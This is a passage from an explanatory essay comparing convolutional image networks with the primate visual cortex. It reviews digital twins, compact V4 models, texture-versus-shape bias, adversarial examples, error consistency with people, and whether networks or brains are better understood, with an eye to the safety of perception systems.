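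The evidence is stronger for V1 than for V4. The researchers analysed only neurons whose average recorded response correlated above 0.4 with the twin's predictions, which included 98% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of those in V4. Some of the suppression could also come from differences in contrast, because images with the same overall energy aren't all equally effective for a nonlinear neuron.

### From 60 million parameters to about 12,000

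A digital twin makes the neurons easier to study but does not explain them. A neuroscientist who models V4 with a deep network may only have replaced one opaque system with another. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) write in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* that the computations "remain buried beneath millions of parameters", and they set out to make the models smaller.

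Researchers first built a very large model of macaque V4, with 60 million parameters. They recorded neurons' responses to images, trained the model on them, used the model to help choose images for the next round of recordings, and repeated the cycle. Each new round tested the model's predictions on real V4 neurons and supplied more training data. Choosing images this way let the researchers use their limited recording time on those that would improve the model most. The final model predicted the neurons' responses well.

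The researchers then searched for much smaller models that gave nearly the same predictions. These compact models had comparable accuracy with about 12,000 parameters each, 5,000 times fewer than the large model. That ratio slightly overstates the reduction, because each compact model predicts one neuron while the large model covers many, so a complete description of V4 would need a great many compact models. But the size of a single compact model is the relevant number for explaining why a particular neuron responds as it does.

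The compact models also had similar filters in their first layers, so different V4 neurons seem to start from much the same description of the image. Each model then combined those filters in its own way. This step, which Cowley and colleagues call consolidation, produced most of the differences in the neurons' preferences.

The researchers examined consolidation most closely in a model of a neuron that detects dots. In a made-up example of such a detector, the shared filters find the left, right, top and bottom edges of bright shapes, and each outputs 1 when it finds its edge. The detector adds the outputs of four filters placed around a small circle, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU. A dot of the right size activates all four filters and gives 1. A long bar activates only two, and a large bright area that covers the whole circle activates none, so both give 0. The compact model may use a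 different mechanism, but researchers can likewise follow it from the filters to the output.

Cowley and colleagues used their analysis to form a hypothesis about the circuit that makes real V4 neurons respond to dots. This is an advance over a 60-million-parameter model that only predicts the responses. The hypothesis could still be wrong about the brain, because a small network and a V4 neuron could detect dots in different ways. To confirm it, researchers would need evidence about the neuron's inputs. For example, they could silence some of the inputs and check whether the response to dots changes as the model predicts.

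Cowley and colleagues also greatly compressed models of V1 and IT, and suggest that this reveals a general principle of the visual cortex. A more cautious reading is that each neuron's responses to the tested images are simpler than they appeared from the large models. Compact models could miss behaviour that appears only with untested stimuli.

### Matching responses to wiring

The nearest equivalent in a brain to a network's weights is a map of which neurons connect to which. The MICrONS project made such a map for about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The map includes roughly half a billion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Before preserving and slicing the tissue, researchers also recorded the visual responses of more than 70,000 of its neurons.

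Digital twins matter here because researchers can test a mouse's twin on new images after the mouse is dead. Recording sessions averaged only 42 minutes, and models trained on one session alone scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on new videos. Using a core trained on other mice raised the scores to between 0.58 and 0.76. Wang and colleagues report that a neuron's properties in the model also predicted which anatomical type of excitatory cell it was. In other MICrONS studies, the model predicted the shapes of neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive most of their input, and which neurons connect to each other.

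The predictions about anatomy are valuable because the researchers had fitted the model to neural activity alone. A model with completely arbitrary internal features would be less likely to get them right. But these predictions are correlations, and they are much weaker evidence about mechanism than the hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve detectors. A wiring map shows that two neurons connect, and the size of a synapse gives some idea of its strength, but neither fully determines how the receiving neuron will respond at a given moment.

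### Feedback, IT and learning

Most of these models largely leave out the cortex's feedback and sideways connections. According to anatomical work that Olshausen cites, less than 5% of the excitatory input to layer 4 of V1, the main entry point for signals from the eyes, comes from the thalamus. Much of the rest comes from other neurons in the cortex. The thalamus may account for more than 5% of the response, because connections differ in strength. In another study he cites, it accounted for less than 35%.

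Researchers therefore know that sideways and feedback connections matter, but not exactly what they compute. Even normalisation, one of the best-supported ideas in the field, describes a result that different circuits could produce. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (2026) develops the view that normalisation comes from neurons amplifying each other's activity in loops, which amplify weak inputs more than strong ones. The theory specifies a circuit to account for the division in the standard formula, and experiments can test it.

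Inferotemporal cortex (IT) is harder to explain than primary visual cortex (V1). The usual tests of V1 models depend on knowing which simple features to vary, and there is no similarly obvious short list for faces or objects. Compact models may make predictions of IT responses easier to study, but the MICrONS wiring map can't show how a monkey's IT neurons become selective for faces, because it comes from a mouse.

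How animals learn to see is another large gap. Wang and colleagues fitted their network by backpropagation, which doesn't show how the mouse developed its neurons. Cadena and colleagues do propose a principle for V1, which is that a network trained to recognise objects ends up with features that predict the responses of V1 neurons. That may help explain why such features are useful. But monkeys don't learn to see from a million labelled photographs, so it can't fully explain how an animal acquires them.

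The experiments also cover only a small part of what animals do with their eyes. In Karantzas and colleagues' recordings, the monkeys held their gaze still while 15 photographs appeared in 2.1 seconds. Outside the laboratory, a monkey chooses where to look, and what it is looking for affects its neurons. Carandini and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys searched natural images for a target. Attention changed how strongly V4 neurons fired and which angles and levels of detail they preferred. A model that takes only the image as input can't reproduce such changes, because it always makes the same prediction for the same image.

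Wang and colleagues' model takes some behaviour into account, but removing the part that handles running speed and pupil size reduced its accuracy by only 2.8%. This may mean that behaviour has little effect on these neurons, or only that a mouse in front of a monitor has little to do. Recordings from animals that hunt, explore or avoid obstacles would help distinguish these explanations.

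## Do convolutional networks see as brains do?

People who supervise a perception system have to guess where it will fail. A driver in a partly automated car, for instance, will probably watch more closely in fog, because people see badly in fog. Such guesses would be a useful guide to safety if networks made the same mistakes as people. Otherwise, the car may misread a scene that any driver would find easy, when the driver has no reason to be on guard.

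The mistakes therefore matter most here, but the best-known evidence that networks resemble brains is about the responses of neurons.

### Networks that predict neurons

In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues published the experiment that Lindsay describes, which found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in macaque V4 and IT. Unlike the makers of a digital twin, they had trained their networks only to recognise objects. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) explain that the test images showed 64 computer-drawn objects from various angles, pasted onto unrelated photographs, so a boat might float in the air above a landscape.

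The experiment suggested that learning to recognise objects leads very different systems to similar solutions. Work on image transformers gives this idea some support for early vision. These models can combine information from the whole picture in their first layer, so nothing in their design forces them to develop local edge detectors. But Mohan and colleagues found features that respond most strongly to stripes at one angle. Turning the stripes by 15 to 40 degrees typically halved the response, which is about as sharp as the tuning of neurons in V1. The result also shows, however, that very different wiring can produce similar features.

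In 2018, DiCarlo's group launched Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models on such comparisons. The neural score measures how well fitted weighted sums of a model's unit activations predict recorded neural responses, as in the 2014 experiment, and is adjusted for noise in the recordings. The behavioural score includes a measure of how closely a model's mistakes match people's, relative to how well people agree with one another.

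The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, estimated the uncertainty in the comparison of mistakes for the 30 highest-scoring models. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. The networks also leave much of the neural data unexplained. According to Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, the best convolutional networks of the time captured only about 50–60% of the explainable variance in macaque V4 and IT.

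### Does a good prediction mean a shared mechanism?

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022) that predicting a neuron's responses does not show that a network sees as the brain does. Their main point was that the network can use different features from the neuron and still predict its responses, if both sets of features happen to occur together in the test images.

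Suppose a neuron responds to the outline of an elephant, and a unit in a convolutional network responds to wrinkled grey skin. In ordinary photographs the two nearly always appear together, so the unit's activity predicts the neuron's almost perfectly. Only an unusual image, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, would reveal the difference. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to rely less on benchmarks and more on controlled experiments that vary one property at a time, as psychologists do.

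Several replies accepted much of the criticism but did not share its pessimism. Tal Golan and colleagues answered that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses about vision, so the failure of some networks does not refute the approach. DiCarlo and colleagues defended common benchmarks and argued that a scientific account of vision needs models that can make a prediction for any image. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) proposes improving the training data and the learning algorithms. Wichmann and Geirhos take a middle position, calling the networks valuable tools and "promising" but not yet adequate models of human object recognition.

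Bowers and colleagues are right about the logic, and later evidence has strengthened their case. If networks and IT used the same mechanism, one might expect more accurate networks to keep getting better at predicting IT. Brain-Score's developers noticed in 2018 that this relationship weakened among the most accurate networks. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that networks had become worse at predicting IT as they became more accurate on ImageNet. This may be because the more accurate networks relied on different parts of an image from those that drove the neurons in recordings. Training networks to use the parts people use removed the trade-off. That result fits the view that training is the problem, but manufacturers still can't assume that a more accurate model is more brain-like.

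### Comparing networks with human brain scans

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam compared 14 networks with the human brain using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They measured how much the brain's response patterns differed between each pair of object categories, such as cats and scissors. They did the same for each layer of a network, without trying to match units with neurons. If ranking the pairs by difference gives a similar order for the brain and a layer, the two organise the categories similarly.

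As earlier studies had found, early layers tended to match early visual areas best, and late layers later areas. In the first experiment, this held for 10 of the 14 networks on ordinary pictures of objects. Three networks, including AlexNet, had layers that matched the early areas as well as one person's brain matched other people's. None had layers that did so for the two later areas, which are thought to correspond to IT in macaques.

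The networks did worse on artificial objects. None fully matched the early visual areas, and only one fully matched a later one. Changing the architecture, training on altered images and adding feedback loops made little difference.

The evidence is stronger for the networks' failures to match the brain than for their matches. "Fully matched" meant that the researchers found no statistically significant shortfall, and with only six participants in the first experiment, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Networks that fell short of a full match could still resemble the brain substantially. Even so, the result for artificial objects is a warning about safety, because a road can contain objects missing from the training data.

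### Texture or shape?

Cat-and-elephant images of the kind described above exist. Geirhos and other researchers made them in 2018 with software that redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another, and called them cue-conflict images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{shape}}{N_{shape} + N_{texture}}$$

N_shape is the number of answers that match the image's shape ("cat"), and N_texture is the number that match its texture ("elephant"). If a network answers with the shape 150 times, the texture 450 times and something else 400 times, its shape bias is 150/600, or 25%, because the 400 other answers are left out.

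Wichmann and Geirhos report that networks trained on ImageNet chose the texture in 57.1% to 82.8% of the counted answers, depending on the architecture. People, who saw each image for a fifth of a second, chose the shape about 96% of the time. This became one of the most cited differences between networks and people.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim of a texture bias. They point out that the software used to make the test images spread the texture over both the object and the background, which gave texture an advantage. The texture also carried over colours and parts of outlines, a problem that *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also illustrates. People answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have led them to favour shape.

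Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt local shape, they cut each picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which leaves most of the texture intact. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28% of its original accuracy, while people kept 76%. When they smoothed away texture instead, the network kept 80%.

A network that recognised objects by texture alone should have coped well with shuffled pieces, so the 28% is strong evidence against that simplest version of the claim. The 80% is weaker evidence, because the smoothing removed only about half the texture by the researchers' measures. They also chose most of the pictures from those a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which could have made that network look more robust than it is.

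The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. Wichmann and Geirhos describe BagNet, a network that processes a picture only as a collection of small patches, with no record of how they fit together. It performed about as well as several standard networks. Early convolutional networks apparently relied heavily on small local patterns, which some researchers call texture and others call local shape. People can cope without these patterns much better than those networks could.

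Training changes this reliance. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures. Subject matter also affects it. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images depended more on colour and models for satellite images more on texture. A finding about photographs of cats may therefore be weak evidence about a model for medical scans.

### Images that match for a network but not for a person

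Two images are metamers for an observer if they differ physically but the observer can't tell them apart. To make a metamer for a network, a program starts with noise and adjusts it until one layer's activations match those for a photograph. Every later layer receives the same input for both images, so the network gives them the same label.

Jenelle Feather and colleagues made such images and showed them to people. People could still recognise the object when the program matched an early layer, but often could not when it matched a late layer, and some of those images looked like noise. The late layers had evidently discarded differences that are obvious to people. A camera is very unlikely to record one of these images by chance, so they are better evidence of how networks represent objects than of how often a deployed system will fail.

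Unusual viewpoints are a more practical concern. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a study in which researchers searched for the angles from which networks recognised objects worst. Accuracy fell from 70–80% on standard photographs to below 20% for most networks, and even the best scored below 50%. The objects were in full view, and the published examples are easy for people. Because the researchers chose the worst angles, these figures don't estimate ordinary performance. But a vehicle can end up on its side after a crash, and a human driver would still recognise it.

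### Small changes that fool networks

The changes in an adversarial example are often too small for a person to notice. In one that Wichmann and Geirhos present, no pixel value changes by more than 1% of its range. A person still sees bananas, but a ResNet-50 labels the image a crocodile. Other changes of the same size make it label the image a baseball or a power drill.

A common explanation for adversarial examples is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit sums 10,000 pixels, half with a weight of 1 and half with a weight of −1. Raising each positively weighted pixel by 0.01 and lowering each of the others by 0.01 raises the total by 100. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 1. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a model can pass tests with random noise and still be vulnerable to deliberately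 designed changes.

The best-known defence against adversarial examples is to include them in the training data. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) found that the more strongly researchers had trained a network this way, the worse it handled random distortions. But the same networks also relied more on shape, and their mistakes became somewhat more like people's.

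Wichmann and Geirhos argue that only networks are known to have this weakness. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change within the 1% limit could make a person see the bananas as a crocodile. They admit that nobody has proved it, partly because researchers can't calculate the most damaging change for a brain, as they can for a network.

Researchers have looked for weaker effects by designing changes with networks and testing them on animals and people:

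- Chong Guo and colleagues (2022) recorded from neurons in monkeys' visual systems. Small designed changes shifted the responses of individual neurons about as much as they shifted units in networks that had been through adversarial training.
- Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) limited the change to as little as 2 of the 256 brightness levels. When people had to say which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, for example, they chose the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.
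- Guy Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that changes designed with ordinary networks hardly affected what people saw. Changes designed with adversarially trained networks often altered the category people reported, though these were larger than the 1% in the banana picture.

The difference between brains and networks is therefore smaller than it first appeared, at least for single neurons, though it remains large for behaviour. A slight preference between two pictures is a much smaller effect than mistaking bananas for a crocodile. A person can also draw on many neurons, so the sensitivity of one need not determine what the person sees.

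### Do networks and people make the same mistakes?

Two observers can both be right 80% of the time and fail on completely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to check for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}, \qquad e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Here o is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies, and e is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance.

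If a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right, they would agree on 68 by chance, so e is 0.68. If they agree on 76, κ is 0.08/0.32, or 0.25. They then share 8 of their 20 mistakes, compared with 4 by chance. The network's other 12 mistakes are on images that the person gets right, the failures a human supervisor is least likely to expect.

In 2020, convolutional networks' mistakes had little in common with people's. On cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. AlexNet, from 2012, scored slightly higher at 0.080. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops, led Brain-Score at the time and predicted neurons well, but its mistakes closely resembled ResNet-50's (0.711) and were no more like people's (0.066).

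But these figures exaggerate the gap. Klein and colleagues show that κ can't be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy. If a person is right on 80% of images and a network on 20%, κ can't exceed about 0.12, however similar their mistakes. This limit matters especially for cue-conflict images, where the shape counts as the right answer and early networks usually gave the texture.

The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues was much broader, with 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs. AlexNet's κ with people was 0.165, ResNet-50's was 0.208 and CLIP's was 0.281. The most accurate model, Noisy Student, got 83% of the images right, but its κ was only 0.169, barely higher than AlexNet's. Wichmann and Geirhos estimate that even the best models are only about half as consistent with people as people are with one another.

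Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, ran newer models on the same images:

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |
| CLIP | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large image transformer | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
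| Imagen, an image generator | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

Imagen classifies a picture by adding noise to it, reconstructing it once for each possible label, and choosing the label whose reconstruction is closest to the original. Its preference for shape is as strong as people's, but its mistakes are far from matching theirs. The second ResNet-50 shows even more clearly that a preference for shape doesn't guarantee human-like mistakes.

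Small differences in the table may mean nothing. Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals, and every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The gap between models and people remained after the recalculation. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark with new distortions, reports values from 0.15 to 0.45. It's hard to say how close 0.45 is to human agreement, because only one person saw each image in that experiment.

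Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted the distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy, leaving out those that reduced people to guessing. When images were moderately hard, convolutional networks' mistakes were more like people's than image transformers' mistakes were. When images were very hard, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' consistency with people fell almost to zero for heavy blur and noise. Models trained on both pictures and text agreed with people well at both levels, but no model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. These picture-and-text models were versions of CLIP and BLIP from 2021 and 2022, so the result may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

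Networks agree with one another far more than they agree with people, and the main reason seems to be their training data. On photographs redrawn in the style of paintings, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.56 with VGG-16, a different architecture trained on the same images. Its κ with another ResNet-50 trained on restyled images was only 0.09. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, cues that work in the training images but fail elsewhere.

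A second network trained on the same photographs makes a poor backup because it will often fail on the same images as the first. A person fails on different images, so could catch many of the network's mistakes, but only by checking the easy scenes as carefully as the hard ones.

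## Which is better understood, the network or the brain?

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (March 2021), Chris Olah of the Circuits project wrote that he was sometimes struck by "how much easier my job is than a neuroscientist's," and gave six reasons why networks are easier to study than brains. Whether networks are also better understood is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

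### Why networks are easier to study

Olah's list starts with recording. A researcher can run millions of photographs through a network, save every unit's response without noise, and return later to the same units. Neuroscientists can record only a sample of neurons, using a limited set of images.

Researchers also know the exact weight of every connection in a network, and the Circuits group used these weights to work out how the curve detectors operate. A complete wiring map of a brain would be less informative, because synapse size is only a rough guide to a connection's strength, and a neuron's shape often shows whether it is inhibitory but doesn't always. Olah slightly overstates the problem in saying that such a map wouldn't give the strength of each connection or show whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell.

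Convolutional networks also have far fewer different things to study, because they reuse their weights across the image. Olah puts human V1 at about 150 million neurons, without giving a source, and InceptionV1's early layers at about 1,000 units, few enough for people to examine every one. This comparison is a bit unfair because it counts every neuron in V1 but only one copy of each unit. On a standard 224×224-pixel image, each of the 64 units in InceptionV1's first layer operates at 112×112 positions, which makes about 800,000 copies, and all five early layers together have about 2.2 million. Counting copies reduces V1's size advantage from 150,000 times to about 70 times. The cortex is repetitive too, with similar neurons serving different parts of the visual field, but a neuroscientist would have to check that what is true of one neuron is true of the others. A network's copies are identical,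 so researchers need to understand only one.

The next advantage Olah lists is feature visualisation. He argues that everything in an optimised image is there because it made the unit respond more, but the later experiments with people did not support this claim. His doubt about the equivalent in neuroscience is still reasonable, because parts of an image optimised on a digital twin may excite the twin without affecting the real neuron.

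Interventions are also easier in networks. Neuroscientists can use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, to switch cells on or off temporarily. In a network, a researcher can set any unit to any value or rewrite individual weights. Olah mentions experiments in which removing units deleted trees and windows from an image generator's pictures, and one in which removing units made a game-playing program unable to see a particular enemy but left its other skills intact.

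Finally, researchers can all study the same network. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron can't record from it, and even the people who found it soon lose access, because electrodes have to come out and animals die. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars, and they can build on each other's work on the units connected to it. Olah adds that he also doesn't have to decide whether an experiment justifies an animal's suffering.

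These are all advantages of access. Studying a system that people already understand completely can help show how much access improves understanding.

### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed the MOS 6502 processor as if it were a brain, treating the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment.

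They knew what a satisfactory explanation would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The instruction might tell the arithmetic unit to add the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit consists of adders, which consist of logic gates, which in turn consist of a few transistors each. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy:

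| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store a state, invert a signal or control the registers | How the groups work together to run a program |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | Their real functions, such as addition, which have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Measuring each transistor's "tuning" | Some transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel | The real roles of the five examples, none of which directly controls that brightness |
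| Comparing pairs of transistors | Very weak correlations between most pairs | Strong coordination across larger groups |
| Averaging activity over each region | Rhythms that looked much like brain waves | That the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall |
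| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording jammed each of the chip's transistors in the "on" position and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. About 1,560 transistors were essential to all three, and about the same number made no difference to any. Of the rest, 200 were essential to two games and 186 to only one. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have concluded that some of those 186 were dedicated to Donkey Kong. Ablation in a network carries the same risk. The 20 units that a scene classifier needed to recognise ski resorts may do something much more general.

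Access was still useful in the study, because the wiring diagram made the simulation possible. The study was also limited, since Jonas and Kording used standard methods on only ten seconds of each game. They think disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They also point out that someone who suspected the chip had adders could have searched for one. The Circuits group worked more like this, forming a hypothesis about a few units and checking it against the weights. In other respects, the chip should have been an easy test, because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and engineers designed it in orderly modules.

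Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, suggests testing neuroscience's methods on trained networks. She sees an advantage in nobody knowing how these networks work, because researchers who already know the answer may steer a method towards it. With a trained network, they would have to use the method to form a hypothesis, then test it with new experiments. When an explanation of brain recordings falls short, researchers can also blame signals from a region they didn't record. They wouldn't have that excuse with a network, because they can record everything in it.

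Complete access may still not be enough. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes a result that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of units. Silencing every possible combination of 20 units would take about a million experiments, and for 100 units about 10^30. Real networks may be easier to understand than the worst case, as the curve detectors evidently were. *Trading places* also reports that a simplified account of a model can fit its behaviour on the training data and then fail on a different kind of data, which is more worrying for safety.

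### Is the training code easier to understand than the network?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that researchers have been trying to understand the wrong thing. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand every line. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog except by listing them.

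Lillicrap and Kording argue that, at least so far, people have only understood things they can describe compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for the board game Go, although people have long written instructional books about it. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because much of what people know about objects doesn't follow from any general principle. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet can't readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and that people can't interpret the compressed versions either.

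Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the rules by which brains grow and learn, like those for artificial networks, might be simple enough to understand, even if the connections that result from a lifetime of experience are not. A person's DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits of information, much of it redundant, and only some of its roughly 20,000 genes affect the brain. They would like neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

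If they are right, networks are much better understood than the brain, because developers already know the learning rule their networks use and neuroscientists don't yet know the brain's. But knowing the rule is of limited use for safety. Two pedestrian detectors could come from identical code, one trained on photographs that include wheelchair users and the other on photographs that don't, and nobody could tell which was which by reading the code. Lindsay noted in her 2020 review that the dataset is the part of the description that is undeniably not compact.

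Compactness is also a problematic test of understanding. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, objects that how easily scientists can use a theory depends on their skills and tools, which improve. A theory can also be easy to use but wrong, and the true explanation may be complicated. These objections seem right, but they do little to help an engineer who has to approve a model this year.

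Lillicrap and Kording are somewhat inconsistent about which system is harder to understand. They write that an ImageNet network is without doubt easier to understand than a human brain, because researchers can run any experiment on it. But they also allow that brains may have features that make them easier to understand, such as strong modularity. The evidence doesn't suggest that neurons have clearer meanings than network units. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that neurons typically encode several concepts at once. Some dopamine neurons, for example, respond both to a stimulus's value and to how much it stands out.

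### Do better predictions come at the cost of understanding?

Neuroscientists increasingly use networks to predict how neurons will respond. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that this improves their predictions but reduces their understanding. She borrows a test from the philosophy of physics, under which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can tell roughly what it implies without doing the exact calculations.

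One of her examples is a method from the 1980s for working out a monkey's intended arm movement from activity in its motor cortex. The method assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and adds these directions together, weighted by each neuron's firing rate. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at 40 spikes per second and one that prefers "left" fires at 10, the predicted movement is down and about 14 degrees to the left. A user can easily see that more firing from the second neuron would shift the movement further left. The method also falsely assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread, but it worked well enough that researchers used it for nearly three decades. A recurrent network, meaning one with feedback loops, later did better, but its users couldn't describe how it related firing to movement.

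Chirimuuta sees the same pattern in vision. The standard model of a V1 neuron, with its filter and normalisation, passes her test because more light in an excitatory region should mean a stronger response. Researchers can also draw it as a simple wiring diagram. Convolutional networks predict responses to natural images better but fail the test. On her account, a simple model can provide more understanding than a more accurate one, even if the simple model is false. She expects this trade-off between accuracy and understanding to last even if researchers learn to extract the equations from a trained network, because the equations would contain too many terms for anyone to grasp at a glance.

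The trade-off seems real for some pairs of models, but Chirimuuta overstates how much predictive accuracy the networks have gained. She writes that they have solved the problem of predicting responses to natural images and cites Cadena and colleagues, whose best network missed nearly half the explainable variance in V1. That network beat a bank of edge and stripe filters, which is much easier to understand, by only six percentage points. In V1, then, using an intelligible model seems to sacrifice fairly little accuracy.

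In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner raise a more basic objection. They accept that accurate models may be harder to understand, but argue that scientists want to understand the brain, and a difficult model could explain more about it than an easy one. They also separate two reasons why networks are opaque. The first is that training produces a network without an explanation of it, which later analysis could provide. The second is that the explanation might be complicated, which would mean more work for scientists. This argument is persuasive if someone can do that work, but for a model with 60 million parameters, that is mostly a hope.

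Cowley and colleagues' compact models of V4 neurons make the hope more realistic. They are about as accurate as the large model, which counts against a strict trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They don't refute Chirimuuta, since even 12,000 parameters are far too many to take in at a glance, and the researchers needed the large model to find the small ones. In *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (The Public's Radio), Cowley still calls scientists' understanding of AI systems "very impoverished", much like their understanding of the brain.

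An experiment with simulated planets suggests that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying laws. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of orbits that followed Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to output the gravitational forces, its outputs implied different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data. It had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for the solar systems in its training data. A perception model could pass its tests in the same way, then fail on a road where its rules of thumb no longer work.

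### The record of human mistakes

People have studied the failures of human vision for well over a century, which gives the brain one clear advantage in this comparison. Much of this work is psychophysics, which measures how physical stimuli affect what people perceive. A person with normal eyesight can make out details about one sixtieth of a degree across, or roughly 3 centimetres at 100 metres. Engineers can use that figure to choose the letter size on a road sign without knowing anything about V1.

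Illusions reveal mistakes that most people share. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, which dates from 1889, two equal lines look different in length because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Measuring the lines doesn't make the effect go away. Failures of attention are more dangerous. Drivers sometimes look straight at an approaching motorcycle and still pull out in front of it.

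Brain injuries are another source of evidence. Damage to V1 on one side of the brain causes blindness in the opposite half of the visual field. During the First World War, the neurologist Gordon Holmes examined soldiers with head wounds and worked out which parts of V1 serve which parts of the field. Damage further along the ventral stream can leave people able to see faces but unable to recognise them. Like the disabled transistors, these cases don't reveal what the damaged part computed. But doctors can use them to predict what a new patient will find difficult, because the main visual areas are in much the same places in everyone.

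A newly trained network has no test record comparable to the one for human vision. Researchers can build a record quickly, because a network can process a million test images in hours. Results from older networks are also some guide, since networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. But the next round of training can make the record out of date, along with the labels on the network's units. A software update may change a model only slightly, but its manufacturer can't know how much without testing it again. Human vision isn't retrained in this way, so measurements from decades ago still apply to today's drivers.

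For predicting which kinds of scene will cause mistakes, human vision is therefore probably the better understood of the two. The network is ahead on each of the four kinds of understanding when they are applied to the system's internal workings:

| Kind of understanding | Convolutional network | Visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting responses | Exact for any given image, because anyone with a copy can run it | Partial, because the best models still miss much of the explainable variance |
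| Controlling responses | Strong, because researchers can calculate how each pixel affects any unit | Limited, because researchers usually have to design images on an imperfect digital twin |
| Describing the mechanism | Partial, because researchers have explained some circuits but only a small share of the weights | Weaker, because wiring maps don't fully determine how neurons respond |
| Knowing the rule that formed it | Nearly complete, because developers wrote the training code and chose the data | Poor, because nobody knows the rules by which the cortex learns |

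## Would understanding the model have prevented known failures?

Researchers can use known failures to check whether understanding a perception model would reveal its faults before anyone gets hurt, because investigators have worked out where some of the faults lay and how they were discovered. Researchers have also planted faults in networks and counted how often people could find them.

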